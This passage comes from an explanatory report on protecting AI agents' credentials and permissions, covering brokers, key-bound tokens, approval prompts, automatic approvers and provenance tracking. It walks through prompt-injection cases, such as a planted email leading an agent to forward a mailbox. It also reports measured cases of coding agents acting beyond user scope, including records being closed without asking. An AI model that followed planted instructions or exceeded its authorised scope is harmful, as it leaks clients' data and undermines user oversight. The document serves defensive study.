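The program gets an ordinary reply, and the token never enters the sandbox.

The broker has to decrypt a request to add a header to it, so programs in the sandbox have to trust the broker's certificate. Anthropic describes an alternative that avoids this, in which a tool outside the sandbox accepts a command from the agent, such as "push this branch", and makes the authenticated request itself.

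Many programs won't start without a key in their settings, so a broker often gives them a meaningless placeholder and replaces it with the real key in outgoing requests.

### Brokers in current products

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, the built-in password store. Its virtual machine gets a token that lasts for one session and permits less than those credentials. Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting the user's credentials. The proxy that fixed Cowork's upload flaw checks for the same token.

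Claude Code's cloud sessions work similarly. The virtual machine holds a short-lived session credential, and a proxy on Anthropic's servers attaches the real GitHub credential. The proxy blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Anthropic wrote in an earlier article that the proxy also checked that the agent pushed only to the configured branch. GitHub now decides which branches the agent can push to by applying the repository's rules, but a rule doesn't stop the agent if the user has permission to bypass it. A freelancer who administers a client's repository may have that permission.

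Developers who build agents on Anthropic's platform can store their users' keys in vaults. The sandbox holds a placeholder, which a broker replaces with the real key when the agent sends a request. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends listing the hosts that may receive the real key and explains that the developer can also restrict the replacement to headers. Otherwise, the broker replaces placeholders in the request body too. The text of a GitHub comment goes in the body, so an injected agent might be able to publish the real key by writing the placeholder in a comment.

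Docker's sandboxes keep keys in the host's password store and overwrite the relevant header on requests to approved domains. For SSH keys, which developers use to sign in to servers and sign code, a program in the sandbox can ask the host to make a signature but can't read or copy the key. Docker's *Manage credentials* lists exceptions. For example, if the user signs in to a third-party agent from inside the sandbox, the real token stays in the sandbox.

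Vercel, a cloud hosting company, lets developers write rules about a request's path and method as well as its destination. A request that matches no rule still goes through, but without the key, unless the developer adds a final rule to reject it (Vercel, *Sandbox firewall*). Cloudflare (2026) has developers write the broker's rules as a short program that runs outside the sandbox and can give each sandbox a different credential.

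| Product | Where the real credential stays | What the sandbox gets | What the broker can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Host's keychain | Session token with less access | Session token on requests to Anthropic |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Anthropic's servers | Session credential | Session and some GitHub actions |
| Anthropic's vaults | Anthropic's servers | Placeholder | Destination and part of the request |
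| Docker | Usually the host's password store | Placeholder | Destination |
| Vercel | Outside the sandbox | No credential | Destination, path, method and headers |
| Cloudflare | Outside the sandbox | No credential | Whatever the developer's program checks |

Brokers can also stop an attacker from supplying a different key. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026), an article for Vercel, describes a broker that overwrites any header the sandboxed program sends if it has the same name as the one the broker adds. If a broker had applied that rule to requests to Anthropic's address, the documents in the Claude Cowork file theft would probably have gone to the user's own account.

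A placeholder may not work for the freelancer's cloud key. Amazon's cloud tools use the secret key to calculate a signature, then send the signature instead of the key. A signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. Anthropic warns that its vaults don't work with programs that sign requests this way. The freelancer would need a tool outside the sandbox to sign the requests.

Anyone using a broker also has to restrict network access separately. Pluto Security examined the Anthropic service that includes these vaults and considers the vault its strongest security property, but found that the default settings turn on all eight tools, always allow their use and don't restrict the network. With those settings, a prompt-injected agent couldn't steal a vaulted key but could still send a client's source code to a stranger.

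Brokers can help organizations whose keys have spread across many machines. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit had found keys in terminal startup files, project folders and configuration files that any user on the machine could read. The new design puts a broker beside each agent's container to hold the agent's keys. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker, within limits on their destination, number and size, but can't take the keys.

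### Testing a vault from inside

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested the vault of their own company, Corvic AI. They ran scripts in its sandbox with one connector at a time, first for FRED, an economic data service, and then for GitHub. They wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand.

Some probe scripts searched for a key inside the sandbox. They checked 20 environment variables, 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, and a GitHub request before it left the sandbox, and found no key.

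Other probes tested whether the vault would send a key to the wrong place. The scripts contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of them returned a key. They also called OpenAI's service while the GitHub connector was attached, and OpenAI replied that the request had no credentials. The scripts then tried two addresses where programs on cloud servers can often obtain temporary credentials, but both attempts timed out.

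All 16 scored probes had the expected result. One was an ordinary GitHub request, which succeeded although the script had no token. That success was necessary to interpret the other results, because a sandbox with no working network wouldn't leak anything either.

FRED rejected the connector's request because the vault put the key in a header instead of in the web address, where FRED requires it. The mistake didn't expose the key, but it left only one connector that showed the vault working as intended.

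The results provide little evidence about how well this approach would withstand a determined attacker. No model tried to get the key, and the researchers didn't run a prompt injection benchmark, which they call the most valuable next step. They also didn't test what happens when an attacker controls an approved website, or when an approved website redirects a request to another address. They couldn't verify how the vault encrypts keys or separates customers.

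Kenney and colleagues also gave eight threats scores out of 25, with and without the vault, based on their own judgment rather than measurements. With the vault, the score for pasting a key into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too much access fell only from 20 to 15, because the vault doesn't change what the service allows the token to do.

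### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system from October 2026 that combines a broker with a microVM. The microVM has no network card, and the agent's programs can reach the outside only through a few channels to a program on the host. That program also keeps a signed record of what passes through the channels.

The freelancer would give the host program a GitHub token and specify the website and header where it may go. Programs in the microVM see a random placeholder. If they send the placeholder to that website in that header, the host program replaces it with the token. If they put the placeholder anywhere else in a request, the host program blocks the request, provided it can read that traffic. It also removes the token from replies, in case a website repeats it.

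The system also restricts which of the agent's changes reach the freelancer's copy of the project folder. The agent's work leaves the microVM as a list of proposed changes, and the host program checks every file before writing any of them. Changes to files that control automated builds or the agent's next run need explicit permission. These restrictions guard against a sandboxed command writing a script that later runs outside the sandbox.

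All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed. In one, a test server received the real secret while the microVM held only a placeholder. In another, a program put the placeholder in an unapproved header, and the host program refused to send it.

Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program many malformed inputs to find mistakes. It found nine flaws, six of them in the network proxy, and Ghosh fixed them all. The most serious could have sent a real secret to an unapproved website without breaching the microVM, and the system's record would have named only the approved site.

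The checks were scripted, and Ghosh notes that researchers have not yet asked a capable agent to find its own way out. The system also doesn't evaluate what the agent sends to an approved website. Some approved websites fetch material from other addresses on request, so the agent could use them to pass a client's code to a stranger.

Ghosh's comparison with other systems lists four agent sandboxes that leave keys inside the sandbox. It omits the products from Docker, Vercel and Cloudflare, which, like Tracekit Box, keep keys out. Tracekit Box's contribution is to combine this protection with checked file changes and signed records.

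### Credentials that fail when copied

A broker protects a bearer credential by keeping it away from thieves. A thief who steals a key-bound token can't use it without the private key. The private key makes signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check but can't create.

With DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", an application creates a pair of keys, and the service ties the application's OAuth token to the public key. With every request, the application sends the token and a fresh signature, made with the private key, that covers the address, the type of request and the time. A thief who has only the token can't make that signature. But DPoP doesn't require the private key to be in hardware, so an infostealer can take both if the application keeps the key in a file beside the token.

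Device-bound session cookies apply the same idea to browsers. Google's version for Chrome is called Device Bound Session Credentials. At sign-in, the browser creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in the computer's security chip where possible. The website then issues a short-lived cookie. To renew it, the browser must sign a random challenge from the website with the private key. A thief can use a stolen cookie until it expires but can't renew it from another computer.

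Key-bound tokens could have prevented the second stage of the Nx theft, in which the thieves used stolen GitHub tokens from their own machines to make private repositories public. Key binding does less against malware still running on the victim's computer, which may be able to get signatures from the security chip. It does nothing against a prompt-injected agent in the freelancer's signed-in browser, because the agent is on the device that holds the key and the website receives a valid signature with the harmful request.

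### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026, Ganesan proposed a system that combines key-bound credentials with limits on what the agent may do. It adapts passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate pair of keys for each website. When a person signs in with a passkey, the browser determines which website the signature is for, so a fake sign-in page can't get a signature that works on the real one. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys by themselves because a person has to make a gesture, such as touching a fingerprint reader, for each sign-in.

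The Agent Authenticator is a program that runs separately from the agent and keeps the agent's private keys in secure hardware. Each agent has a different key for each service, so a key for GitHub doesn't work at the mail provider. The harness gives the authenticator the destination address from the live connection, and the model can't change it. If planted text sends the freelancer's agent to a fake GitHub site, the authenticator has no key for that address and can't sign in.

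The freelancer sets the limits in a mandate, a statement signed with the freelancer's own passkey. A mandate specifies:

- the agent's key and how well the hardware must protect it
- the services the agent may use and what it may do there
- the actions that need fresh approval
- whether the agent may pass part of the task to another agent
- when the permission ends

For example, the freelancer could let the agent propose changes to one client's repository until Friday but require approval for it to publish a release. When the agent tries to propose a change, GitHub sends a random challenge. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the challenge together with a description of the action. GitHub checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived DPoP token.

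When the agent tries to publish the release, the authenticator sends a summary to the freelancer's phone. The freelancer approves with a passkey, and the approval covers only that release, so an attacker can't reuse it for another. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the second agent's mandate can be narrower than the first's but not broader.

Every signature also includes a counter that must increase. If GitHub receives a counter that hasn't gone up, someone may have copied the key, so GitHub revokes it.

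Ganesan hasn't fully implemented the design and reports no measurements of its speed, usability or security. The security analysis is an informal argument. It includes a table of how Ganesan thinks the design would have handled five real incidents.

The table rates the Nx theft as blocked because the script would have found no credentials on the disk. That rating assumes that every service the developer uses has adopted the system. The authenticator doesn't sign for programs it didn't launch, but if the agent had installed Nx, the script might have counted as part of the agent. The mandate would then have been the main protection, by blocking the creation of a public repository.

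Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, and that someone with administrator access could defeat the check. People may also approve requests without reading them. The design, like Hossen's authority envelope, works best when the service supports it. For services that don't, the authenticator can broker ordinary tokens, but these have the usual weaknesses of bearer credentials.

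### Misuse without theft

An attacker may be able to misuse a credential without having a copy of it. Ubl and Arora point out that a broker stops programs from taking secrets away but doesn't stop them from making unexpected requests while they run.

Suppose a planted email leads the freelancer's agent to ask the mail provider to forward all future messages to a stranger. The request goes to an approved address, so the broker adds the mail token. The agent never sees the token, but the stranger starts receiving clients' messages and password reset links. Replacing the token afterward wouldn't stop the forwarding, because the rule is a setting in the mail account that stays until someone removes it.

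A broker that checks actions could prevent this by allowing requests that read messages or save drafts and refusing changes to settings. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes such a broker, which grants the agent specific actions instead of general use of a key, much like Hardy's capabilities. The researchers have built a prototype and outlined how to test it against prompt injection and tool misuse.

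Checking the action works less well when a harmful request has the same form as a useful one, for example when a reply to one client contains another client's plans.

An agent can also use a credential it doesn't hold to get a new credential that it does hold. If the broker lets it manage the freelancer's cloud account, the agent may be able to ask the provider for a new key, which the reply will contain. Anthropic warns that its vaults don't hide tokens in replies. Tracekit Box removes known secrets, but those can't include a key that was just created. The mailbox has the same problem, because a password reset link is a credential that arrives as ordinary text.

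The table compares the designs against four attacks. The results follow from how the designs work, not from tests, and assume that every service supports the designs.

| Attack | Broker that checks the destination | Broker that also checks the action | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script copies a key and uses it elsewhere | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Agent forwards all mail to a stranger | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the rules exclude settings | Stops it if the mandate excludes settings or the freelancer refuses approval |
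| Agent asks the cloud provider for a new key | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the rules exclude new keys | Stops it if the mandate excludes new keys or the freelancer refuses approval |
| Agent puts one client's plans in a reply to another | Doesn't stop it | Probably doesn't stop it | Stops it only if replies need approval and the freelancer notices |

### The broker as a target

A broker holds many keys in one place, so an attacker who takes it over could gain more than by taking over any single sandbox. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 disclosure by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. The company had detected unauthorized access to the store where customers kept secrets for their applications, and it advised affected customers to replace their secrets. The disclosure doesn't show that the intruders took or used every secret.

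An attacker may also be able to use the broker without breaking into it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace could use that workspace's vaults when starting a session. For example, a thief with such a key could have started an agent with access to a customer's Slack account without seeing the Slack token. The API key therefore needs at least as much protection as the credentials in the vaults.

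The broker on the freelancer's laptop is only as safe as the place where it keeps its keys. Docker normally uses the operating system's password store, but on Linux machines without one it saves secrets in a file. Any program that can read that file can take the secrets, including malware that the freelancer runs outside the sandbox. Docker also makes stored keys available to every new sandbox unless the user assigns them to a particular one. The freelancer would need to assign each client's key to that client's sandbox to keep an agent working for one client from using another client's key.

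With the keys in one place, the freelancer can replace a key once instead of searching through projects for copies, and can cut off every agent by turning off the broker. But the broker needs more careful testing than the programs it serves. Ghosh's most serious flaw and Anthropic's failed proxy were both in newly written code that handled network requests.

### Services that offer only broad tokens

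A broker can't change what a token permits at the service. It would have kept PocketOS's agent from finding the overly broad token in a file. But if the agent's job had been to manage servers at Railway, a broker that checked only the destination would have attached the token to the deletion request.

The freelancer can partly compensate by having the broker allow only some of what the token permits. Many GitHub requests include the repository's name in their address, so a rule could restrict the agent to one client's project even if the token covers every client's. But GitHub also has an interface that receives every kind of request at a single address, so the broker would have to block that interface or read the body of each request sent to it.

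Someone has to write these rules for every service and update them when the service changes, much as Meng and colleagues had to list GitLab's functions for ceLLMate. This approach doesn't work for some services. For example, Vercel's broker can allow a program to connect to a PostgreSQL database but can't add credentials to the connection, so the program has to hold the password itself.

Narrower tokens from the service would be more dependable, because their limits would still apply if someone stole a token or bypassed the broker. Ganesan's mandates would provide such limits, but services have no settled standard to adopt. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, reports that in April 2026 the security section of one draft standard still contained only the words "TODO Security".

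## How would permissions and approvals change?

Even with a broker guarding the freelancer's mail token, an agent product needs a way to decide whether the freelancer wanted a particular email sent. Most products show the user an approval prompt or have a second model answer in the user's place.

### What approval prompts achieve now

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts concern harmless commands, and users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work.

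Anthropic tested people's attention in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people with something to lose might do better. But that doesn't explain the decline during a session, which suggests that each extra prompt makes later ones less useful.

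Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them turned off. Almost half of the people who use Claude Code from a terminal have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules approve every program in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do nearly anything. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works.

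Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent, so users see fewer prompts about actions on their laptops, but it doesn't improve the prompts about actions in their mailboxes.

### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of the remaining approval prompts with a model that approves or blocks each action. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

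Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harness that lets the agent read files and edit the project without review. The approver reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and connector calls. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read, so instructions planted in an email can't reach it directly. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reasons about them. When the approver blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

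In Anthropic's tests, the approver missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The sample is small, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. The approver also blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

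The approver still did much better than the paid testers, blocking 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. But Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The approver's benefit against prompt injection is less clear. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time with approvals turned off, so the approver had few successful attacks left to stop. OpenAI's equivalent for Codex made a larger difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

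Automatic approvers do much worse when the user's request is vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 128 tasks such as deleting old files, often without saying whose files the agent could delete. When the agents tried to exceed the intended limits, Claude Code's approver allowed 54 percent of the actions, Qwen Code's 80 percent and Codex's 93 percent.

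These rates are so high partly because the benchmark deliberately leaves limits unstated. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. A stronger model can't reliably enforce a rule it hasn't been given. With stronger models, Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions as before. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the slower check, and the product treats that refusal as a block.

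### What a prompt leaves out

A permission prompt for a shell command shows the text of the command, which may not identify the asset it would affect. If the freelancer's agent asks to run a script called "deploy", the prompt doesn't show which client's servers the script will change.

Yang and colleagues measured a similar problem with commands that cancel a computing job by its number, which doesn't show whose job it is. Even with the limits stated, models that saw only the request and the commands approved 60 percent of the out-of-scope cancellations. When the researchers added the earlier tool results, which could show the owner, the rate fell to 4 percent. A person who sees only the command has the same difficulty.

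Changes to business records can look even more harmless. In WorkOS's *Your agent's permission model stops at your home folder* (2026), a coding agent asks before running a command to delete a folder, but closes 214 customer records without asking when told to clean up old sales opportunities. WorkOS offers this as an illustration, not a test, and sells a product that checks such requests. Some products, such as Claude Desktop, would ask before changing the records. But a user who has chosen "Always Allow" for the tool that updates records gets no prompt, however many records the agent changes.

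WorkOS explains that a command to delete a folder looks dangerous to anyone who knows the syntax, while a request to archive customer records looks the same whether the records are dead leads or the company's biggest deals. The folder may also be easier to restore than the records if its project has saved versions.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends prompts that show the action, its target, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The freelancer might then see: "Send this reply to client B. It includes text from client A's email." The user should also be able to edit the action or approve it just once. The review recommends reserving such prompts for important decisions, but describes the right number of prompts as an unsolved problem.

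### Permission for one task

An OAuth grant usually gives an application the same access for every task. Under task-limited permission, the agent gets only the access that the current task needs, and the access ends with the task. If the freelancer asks the agent to reply to client A's latest email, the agent could read messages from client A and send one reply to client A's address within the next hour. Hossen's authority envelope and Ganesan's signed mandates are versions of this idea.

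Surapani and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a user who asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The task permits only reading the calendar, so the software refuses both the salary lookup and the email without having to recognize the instruction as an attack.

Task limits can also contain the damage when one agent gives work to another. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker that issues each sub-agent a token covering only its part of the job. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent with such a token could take 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it had the main agent's broad token. With the narrow token, the damage depended on the task and not on the size of the account. The ratio itself means little, because the researchers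 chose the size of the simulated environment. The researchers, who work for a company that sells agent security, also report that three widely used agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) include no such limits by default.

Even one sentence limiting what an agent may do can help. Yang and colleagues added such a sentence to each request, saying, for example, that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a certain person and project. When the approvers reviewed the same actions again, they allowed 8 to 26 percent of the out-of-scope ones, compared with 67 to 92 percent before. They also blocked only 2 or 3 percent of legitimate actions, compared with 10 to 42 percent before.

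The sentence worked even better as an instruction to the agents. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action. But the tests included no attacker, and a hijacked agent might ignore the sentence, so software outside the agent still has to enforce the limits. That software should also treat the limits as firm. In one run, Codex's approver rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized but approved 16 of them, mostly because the effects seemed small or reversible.

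### Permission by asset and reversibility

Permissions can also depend on what an action affects and whether the user can undo it. Surapani and colleagues suggest giving agents narrow, logged access for low-risk reading and having the service check medium-risk actions. They also suggest asking the user again before external messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and software releases.

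Reading a mailbox can be risky, because a password reset message can give an agent access to another account. The table shows how the freelancer might set the rules.

| Action | What is at stake | Can the freelancer undo it? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a client's messages | The client's confidential plans | Not if they leak | Allow only for that client's task |
| Read a password reset message | Other accounts | Only partly | Refuse |
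| Save a draft | Very little | Yes | Allow |
| Move messages to the trash | Correspondence | Yes, for a limited time | Allow up to 20 a day |
| Delete messages permanently | Correspondence | Perhaps not | Refuse |
| Send a reply | Reputation and confidential plans | No | Ask, and show where the text came from |
| Forward all future mail | The whole mailbox | Can stop it but not recover leaked messages | Refuse |

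These rules would produce few prompts, because the agent only has to ask before sending. They also don't rely on a model's judgment to prevent the worst outcomes. WorkOS recommends a similar minimum set of fixed rules, with a model that can add restrictions but never remove them. The table's rule on password resets is probably the hardest to enforce, because a mail filter has to recognize those messages and will miss some.

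### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which abilities an agent can combine. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

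Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but extended the last property to include any change, such as deleting files.

The freelancer's mail agent has all three properties. The freelancer could remove the first by letting the agent process mail only from trusted senders, though this fails if an attacker takes over a client's account. The freelancer could remove the second by giving the agent an empty test mailbox, which is safe but useless for real work. The practical choice is to restrict the third by letting the agent write drafts that the freelancer checks before sending.

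An agent's combination of capabilities can sometimes change partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent researches on the open internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. Surapani and colleagues propose a related rule, under which an agent that has read untrusted content needs fresh authorization before it can write or send anything.

The Rule of Two is easy to apply because it doesn't require anyone to list individual actions. But it is crude, since it treats a one-line reply to a client the same as a transfer of the freelancer's savings. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, the rule wouldn't have required supervision for an agent that read only trusted files and deleted the wrong ones. When a task needs all three properties, the rule usually relies on human approval,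 which brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL and FIDES let an agent handle untrusted text while limiting what the text can affect. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain CaMeL, which uses two models and a program that runs between them. Suppose the freelancer asks the agent to summarize client A's latest email and send the summary to a colleague:

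1. The planning model reads the freelancer's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets a summary and sends it to the colleague.
2. The program fetches the email and stores the text as a value. The planning model never sees the text.
3. A separate model reads the email and writes the summary. This model has no tools, so it can't send anything even if it follows planted instructions.
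4. The software running the program records that the summary came from client A's email and who is allowed to read it.
5. Before it sends the message, the software checks its policies. If the colleague isn't allowed to read client A's mail, it refuses.

A planted instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger fails because the program has no such step and the email can't add one. But the instruction could still make the summary false or affect any detail that the program takes from the email, such as an address. The policies in the last step are meant to catch harmful uses of such details.

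FIDES labels data by how confidential it is and how far to trust its source. According to Surapani and colleagues, FIDES carries these labels through the agent's work and enforces fixed policies based on them. For example, a policy could keep text in client A's email from reaching client B, or keep a stranger's email from influencing a payment.

Researchers ran early tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while doing office-style tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of the tasks.

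In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the benchmark to groups of agents and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when each agent used it separately. Their own version, multi-CaMeL, reduced this to 0.0 percent. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, but the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

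Multi-CaMeL is designed to close a gap that remains when each agent is protected separately. In a demonstration of that gap, a main agent requested information about job applicants from a database agent, then instructed a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The main agent included the summary in its request, so the notification agent treated the planted text as part of its user's instructions and also emailed the data to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent can still distinguish untrusted text from instructions.

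CaMeL ran without any data policies in these experiments, so the results show how well it keeps attackers from changing an agent's steps, but not how well policies like the one about the colleague would work.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming language for a similar purpose. The agent writes each action as code, which a compiler checks in full before any of it runs. The compiler rejects code that uses a tool the agent doesn't have, and an optional setting also restricts where data can go. With a capable model, the system solved 76.0 percent of 392 tasks on a standard agent benchmark, about as many as an ordinary agent. The benchmark didn't measure resistance to attack.

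The freelancer's usual request, "read the client's latest email and fix the bug it describes", doesn't work well with CaMeL. The planning model has to write the steps without reading the email, but the email determines which files need to change. The freelancer could read the email first and describe the bug in the request, which is safer but leaves them doing part of the work.

### Services offer only broad permissions

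Task-limited permission works best if the mail provider can enforce it, and most providers can't. Surapani and colleagues point out that an OAuth scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the user authorized. A thief can also do great damage with a broad token. In August 2025, thieves used tokens from an AI chat agent's connection to Salesforce, a customer database service, to export data from more than 700 organizations, according to WorkOS.

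The reviewers reply that some of the technical pieces already exist. A published extension to OAuth lets an application request permission for a specific transaction. Since July 2026, the MCP specification has let an agent start with narrow access and ask for more when an action requires it. But services have no common way to describe a task, so a mail provider and GitHub might interpret the same limit differently.

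Services also have little reason to add the new checks quickly, because they would pay for them while their users got most of the benefit. The reviewers say that a similar split slowed the adoption of email authentication. They suggest regulation and making companies liable for harm if they fail to narrow an agent's access. Until then, the freelancer has to rely mostly on a broker's rules.

### Users can't write policies

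Few people could write a formal policy for their mailbox, and fewer would keep it up to date. A model could translate the user's request into a policy, but Surapani and colleagues warn that using the agent's own model for this is circular. An attacker who influenced the model could get it to write a policy that permits the attack. ceLLMate reduces this risk by having a model choose from ready-made policies before it sees any web content.

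The reviewers suggest two other approaches. The software can propose limits in plain language for the user to approve, narrow or reject. Or it can offer templates for common jobs, such as "answer one client", which are easier to check but less flexible. Neither approach has formal guarantees yet, and a user may approve a proposed policy as carelessly as any other prompt. But approving one policy per task requires far fewer decisions than answering a prompt for every command.

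Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a useful policy can be short, since their limits fit in a sentence. But they took those limits from the benchmark's answers, so every limit was complete and correct. They didn't test the partial or mistaken limits that a busy freelancer might write.

### Tight rules and open-ended work

People often use an agent because they don't know what a job will involve. If the rules are too strict, the agent stops whenever it needs something unexpected, and the user may turn the rules off. WorkOS calculates that 50 agents each making 20 tool calls an hour would generate 100 approval requests an hour even if only a tenth of the calls needed a person's approval.

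Surapani and colleagues accept that people may work around strict limits. They argue that researchers should report how often a defense blocks legitimate work, because a system that refuses everything would score perfectly on security. They also propose giving routine actions a quick check and saving the full review for new or risky ones. This would reduce delays, but an attacker might learn to make a harmful action look routine.

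Stating the limits can also help an agent finish its work. In Yang and colleagues' repeated tasks, the share that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 percent for Codex. Qwen Code improved only from 21 to 49 percent, partly because it kept trying to save notes to a memory file it didn't have permission to write to. However, these tasks were well defined, and each had a known list of things the agent was allowed to change.

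A request such as "deal with my email while I'm away" has no such list. If the agent can only write drafts, a client with an urgent problem has to wait for the freelancer to return.

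## What should monitoring and recovery cover?

An agent that answers email while the freelancer is away may do something that the rules allow but the freelancer would have refused. Monitoring affects how soon the freelancer finds out, and its records affect how much the freelancer can repair.

### What the machine's own monitoring misses

Companies usually monitor their computers with endpoint security software, which records the programs that start, the files they open and the addresses they contact. The software can catch a malicious package that reads a key file and contacts an unknown site, but it is much worse at detecting a misled agent.

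Agents are hard to monitor partly because they do the same things as developers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that both edit files, install packages, run tests and open encrypted connections. Many agents also run inside a legitimate program such as a code editor, so an alert about that program would go off all day. *AgentSight* (2025) uses the term "semantic gap" for the underlying problem, which is that a monitor can track every file access without revealing what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, an agent that adds a back door to the freelancer's project edits the same files as one that fixes a bug.

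The mailbox is even harder to monitor from the laptop. The laptop makes an encrypted connection to the mail provider whether the agent reads one message or deletes a thousand. If the connector runs on someone else's server, the laptop may not contact the mail provider at all.

Isolation can hide even more. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, looks like a single process to endpoint security software. In May 2026, Anthropic offered administrators event logs they could retrieve afterward, but acknowledged that this wasn't live monitoring. Its current documentation, *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, describes a live stream that includes every tool call and whether the user approved it. All the events that follow from one prompt share an identifier, so an administrator can reconstruct what Claude did. Only Team and Enterprise plans include the stream.

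The second gap that Anthropic reports is harder to close because, once planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized call. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness that IBM researchers found when they attacked two commercial agent products in 2025. The existing monitoring didn't flag the attacks because the activity came from trusted internal services.

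Endpoint software is starting to monitor the individual steps an agent takes. Microsoft has a preview feature that uses hooks in Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent to scan the user's prompt, each proposed tool call and each result for prompt injection. It can block or only record what it finds, and Microsoft advises customers to start with recording so they can check its accuracy. It may not detect the agent's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong database.

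Microsoft's software also maps what an agent could reach. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) gives the example of a desktop agent that has no cloud permissions of its own but inherits an Amazon account's access to stored data and encryption keys. A map like this can show the freelancer which services' records to check after an attack, though it won't detect the attack itself.

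### Records kept by the service

The mail provider can record which messages someone opened, sent or deleted, and GitHub can record who changed a repository. These records can't easily be altered by an attacker who takes over the laptop, and they don't depend on the agent's own report, which may be wrong.

The main weakness of logs is that they often don't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If the agent works through the freelancer's own session or token, every later log records its actions as the freelancer's, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) explains. The freelancer may then be unable to tell which of last month's deletions were their own.

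A separate identity for the agent solves this, and GitHub gives its own Copilot agent one. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each event identifies the actor as an agent and records who started the work and, where there is one, the agent's session identifier. Enterprise account owners can search the last 180 days of events. The agent's code changes also link to its session logs, so a reviewer can see why it made them. Another company's agent using the freelancer's token wouldn't normally be logged this way.

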